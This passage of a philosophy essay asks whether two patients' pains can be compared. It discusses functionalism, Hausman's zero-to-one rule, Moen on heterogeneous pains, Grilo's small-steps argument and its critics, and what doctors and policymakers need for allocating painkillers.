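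This is a good reply, but Nora feels her pain, whereas nobody feels their absolute speed. If this pain in her foot had been her first experience, with nothing to compare it to, it would presumably still have felt bad, and worse than a slight itch would have felt. If so, its badness isn't only a relation to her other feelings, and it is hard to see why it couldn't be greater or less than the badness of Paul's pain. Someone who doubts that an isolated experience could have a definite strength will not accept this, and nobody can do the experiment.

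### Does the doubled patient differ at all?

A functionalist can reject the puzzle. If a state is pain because of what causes it and what it does, its strength presumably also depends on what it does. Doubling everything Nora feels leaves these causes and effects the same, so the "doubled" Nora has the same pain as before. The middle column of the table describes the same feelings as the first column in different units, just as 70 inches and 177.8 centimetres are the same height.

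Someone who thinks pain has a felt quality beyond what it does will object that functionalism leaves out what we wanted to compare. A sceptic can accept functionalism and still object that it doesn't explain how to compare Nora with Paul. Much of what a pain does depends on the person's other states. Nora would give up a concert to be rid of her pain, but this shows only how much she minds it compared with how much she likes concerts.

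The functionalist could compare the two pains using effects that have a common unit, such as lost sleep. Suppose that Nora would sleep eight hours without pain and now loses three, while Paul would sleep five and loses two. Nora loses more hours, but Paul loses a larger share of his sleep (40% against 37.5%). Functionalism doesn't determine which of these matters. If some effects are greater for Nora and others are greater for Paul, a functionalist may have to say that neither pain is definitely worse. But if Nora can't sleep, talk or think because of her pain while Paul is reading the newspaper, her pain is worse because all its effects are greater.

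### Setting everyone's worst pain at 1

Another way to compare people is to set the ends of everyone's scale to the same values. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman discusses this as the zero-to-one rule, which sets the bottom of each person's preference ranking at 0 and the top at 1, then compares how far up each person is. According to a summary he has called accurate, he argues that this is the only correct way to compare two people if a person's well-being is just how far the world matches their preferences. He thinks the rule has unacceptable results, and concludes that well-being must be something else.

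For pain, the rule would set no pain at 0 and each person's worst pain at 1. If Nora's and Paul's ratings are evenly spaced, both are at 0.7 and their pains are equally bad. If the ratings only rank each person's pains, we can learn almost nothing from the rule. Hausman points out that we can compare only three places in a ranking between people: the bottom, the top and somewhere in between. A 2 and a 9 would both be in between.

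Hausman's argument for the rule doesn't transfer well to pain. He says that two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally well off because neither has any satisfied preferences. That reasoning supports treating "no pain" as the same for Nora and Paul, since neither has any pain. But it doesn't apply to their worst pains, because both are then in pain and one could easily be in worse pain than the other.

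The top of the scale can also move for reasons unrelated to the patient's pain. Suppose Nora reads about cluster headaches, and the worst pain she can imagine rises from 100 units to 140. Her pain is still 70, but her score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Hausman admits that his version similarly counts people as better off if they are good at imagining misery.

Using the worst pain that each person can actually feel is even worse. Suppose a drug permanently halves every pain Paul could ever have. His back pain falls from 105 to 52.5, and his worst possible pain falls from 150 to 75, so his score stays at 0.7. The rule would show no benefit from any painkiller that works equally well on every pain. In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, one commenter objects that the rule would give a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best the same value as a human's. Whether or not bacteria have good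 and bad states, the same problem arises for a man who can't feel anything worse than a stubbed toe, because his stubbed toe would count as much as Nora being burned alive.

Many defenders of the rule present it as a way of treating people fairly, not as a discovery about their feelings. It stops people from claiming more than their share by saying they are unusually sensitive. But if Nora really is unusually sensitive, ignoring this is unfair to her. In a critical note on *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that the rule is the only way to compare preferences. Hausman also holds that an account of well-being fails if it doesn't permit acceptable comparisons, and Weintraub argues that this test would undermine other plausible accounts.

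List suggests the more flexible method of choosing one or two situations and assuming they are equally good or bad for everyone. Suppose Nora and Paul have both had a kidney stone, which Nora would rate 9 and Paul would rate 7. If we assume kidney stones hurt them equally and their ratings have a true zero and even spacing, Nora's present pain is 7/9 as bad as a kidney stone and Paul's is as bad as one, so Paul's is worse. This is magnitude matching with a kidney stone in place of a lamp, and it is only as good as the assumption about kidney stones. List describes such assumptions as normative, meaning we choose them partly because of how we think people should be treated. They are probably still closer to the truth than assuming everyone's worst imaginable pain is the same.

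### Is there one scale for every pain?

Nora's pain burns and Paul's aches, and this difference could make the pains hard to compare even if one person felt both. Suppose Nora also gets back pain that aches just as Paul's does. She can now attend to both pains, but she may still be unable to say which is worse.

Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, calls this the heterogeneity objection. He uses "pain" for any unpleasant experience, including headaches, hunger pangs, guilt, boredom and the smell of sour milk. These don't seem to share any one feeling, and if they don't, it is unclear what we could measure them all by. Even ordinary bodily pains can throb, stab or sting, and none of these sensations is just a larger amount of another.

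One answer is that pains are alike in that we want them to stop. Moen rejects this with an objection Heathwood's critics also raise, that we seem to want a pain to stop because it hurts. He also rejects a view he finds in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, that each pain is a neutral sensation plus a separate feeling of unpleasantness, which rises and falls like the reading on a gauge. When you jam your finger, you feel one thing, in the finger. If you eat chocolate while pinching yourself, you can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, and a single gauge couldn't show both.

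Moen himself thinks that pleasure and pain are two sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. He borrows a comparison with volume from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, rain and birdsong sound very different, but each has a volume, and volume is not an extra sound alongside them. In the same way, a burn and an ache can feel completely different and still be unpleasant to a greater or lesser degree. Moen concludes that we can rank them, because a dimension by definition allows for more and less.

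This answers the objection by showing that the variety of pains is compatible with a single scale, but it doesn't show that there is one. Sounds also differ in how annoying they are, and a quiet dentist's drill can be more annoying than heavy rain. Annoyance probably depends on several things, such as pitch, roughness and what the sound reminds us of, and there may be no exact way to weigh them against each other. If unpleasantness is more like annoyance than like volume, some pairs of pains may have no definite order.

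We can't tell which it is from Nora's uncertainty. Suppose she can't say whether the burn or the ache is worse, and then the burn becomes slightly milder. If the two had been exactly equal, the ache should now be worse, but she may still be unable to choose. Some philosophers take cases like this to show that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Klocksiem thinks the explanation is vagueness or complexity. Nora may also judge her pains too imprecisely to notice a small change, as people often do with weights and lengths.

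### From one pain to another in small steps

In February 2026, Vasco Grilo argued in *All pains are comparable?* that every pain can be compared with every other. If someone's hand is in hot water, he reasons, raising the temperature by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C, far less than anyone could measure, surely can't make the pain incomparably worse. Since this is true at every temperature, he concludes that the pains at any two temperatures are comparable. He says the same about moving a single electron in someone's body by a tiny distance. Small enough steps connect any state of the body to any other, so he thinks all human pains are comparable, and since all life has a common ancestor, he thinks the pains of all organisms are too.

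He accepts the consequences. He would rather warm slightly cold soil for enough nematodes (tiny worms) than prevent a trillion human-years of extreme torture.

Alfredo Parra replied that small physical changes can have large effects. A neuron fires only when its voltage passes a threshold, and then it fires fully. Magnets lose their magnetism at a critical temperature, and some metals suddenly lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, changes that physicists call phase transitions. Parra also mentioned topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. Stretching a rubber ball doesn't change the number of holes in it, until a tiny further stretch punctures it. Extreme pain might similarly depend on something in the brain that appears suddenly.

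Grilo answered that a magnet's strength falls smoothly to zero as it approaches the critical temperature. He is right, but his more important reply is that a sudden jump would not prevent comparison. Density drops suddenly when water boils, and we can still say how many times denser water is than steam. Parra would need a jump that made the two pains impossible to compare, and none of Parra's examples from physics is like that.

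But Grilo's reply creates a problem for his conclusion about the nematodes. He says that a magnet above the critical temperature has zero times the magnetism it had below it. If torture were so terrible because of a property that mild discomfort lacks entirely, no amount of mild discomfort would produce any of it, because any number times zero is zero. Grilo has to assume that even the mildest discomfort has a little of this property, and the argument from small steps doesn't show that it does.

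A more basic problem with the argument is that distant pains may not be comparable even if neighbouring ones are. Suppose Nora's pain burns at 3 and aches at 1. The ache rises from 1 to 3 in tiny steps, each making the pain slightly worse. Then the burning falls from 3 to 1 in tiny steps, each making it slightly milder. Every pain in the series is comparable with the one before it, but we still don't know whether the first pain is worse than the last, which burns at 1 and aches at 3.

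Grilo told Parra that his argument still works if pain has several dimensions, as long as any two neighbouring states are comparable. Those states would have to include two pains where one aches very slightly more and burns very slightly less than the other. But whether the extra aching makes up for the reduced burning is the original question, applied to smaller differences. Grilo's evidence is that such pains would feel practically the same. That doesn't show they belong on one scale, since two shades of green can look practically the same without one being 1.0001 times the other.

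If "comparable" means that one pain is a definite multiple of the other, the chain does hold, because we can multiply the ratios together. But Grilo would then be assuming that neighbouring pains have a definite ratio, which is most of what he wants to prove.

We also have reason to distrust his intuition that a tiny change couldn't matter. In the discussion of Hausman's paper, a commenter compares a similar claim about moral value to the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. Philosophers disagree about how to solve the paradox, but it shows that the claim "no small step makes the difference" can be very convincing and still lead to a false conclusion.

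In March 2026 Grilo described what he considered the weakest part of his argument. If each pair of neighbours has only a 99% chance of being comparable, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of holding, or about 0.004%. This calculation understates that chance because it treats the steps as independent. If all pains lie on one scale, every step holds, and if they don't, many steps could fail together.

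Another commenter, Jim Buhler, pointed out that someone can accept that all pains are comparable in theory and still think torture is so much worse than a pinprick that it will often matter more in practice.

### What doctors and policymakers need

Doctors often don't need to know whose pain is worse. If there is enough medicine for everyone, a doctor can adjust Nora's dose until she feels better and do the same for Paul, comparing how each patient feels only with how that patient felt before.

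If there is only one dose of painkiller, the comparison the doctor needs to make depends on the doctor's goal. Harsanyi distinguishes comparing how well off people are from comparing how much they would gain. A doctor who wants to help the patient who is worse off only needs to know whose pain is worse now, not by how much. A doctor who wants to relieve as much pain as possible needs to know whose pain the dose would reduce more, which doesn't require knowing who is worse off.

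Suppose the dose would lower Nora's pain from 7 to 5 and Paul's from 7 to 3. The dose would help Paul more unless each of Nora's points represents more than twice as much pain as each of his. In the table, one of his points equals 15 units, and one of hers equals 10, or 20 if we double everything she feels. The dose would relieve 60 units of Paul's pain and either 20 or 40 of Nora's, so Paul benefits more either way. A doctor who thinks the amount of pain in a point is unlikely to differ by more than a factor of two between similar people can choose Paul without knowing whose pain is worse.

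Sometimes we only need to know who is in pain, as when a hospital treats everyone in pain before anyone who isn't. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's separate rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions, including that no single person always decides. List shows that methods meeting these conditions become possible if we can compare people's levels, their gains and losses, or just which side of a meaningful zero each person is on. The hospital needs only the last of these comparisons, with zero meaning no pain.

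Policymakers usually deal with groups. A health service deciding between nerve pain and back pain can't balance its groups by random assignment, as a drug trial does, but averaging over many patients still helps. Suppose the pain behind a rating of 7 varies between people with a standard deviation of 30% of its average. The difference between one patient like Nora and one like Paul then has a standard deviation of about 42% of that average, so we can infer little from their matching 7s about whose pain is worse. The difference between the averages of two groups of 1,000 patients has a standard deviation of only about 1.3%.

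This works only if the two groups use the scale in the same way on average. If people with nerve pain tend to imagine a worse pain at the top of the scale, adding more patients won't remove the error. The health service could check for this error by comparing the groups' lost sleep, lost work and ratings of a pain that both have had.
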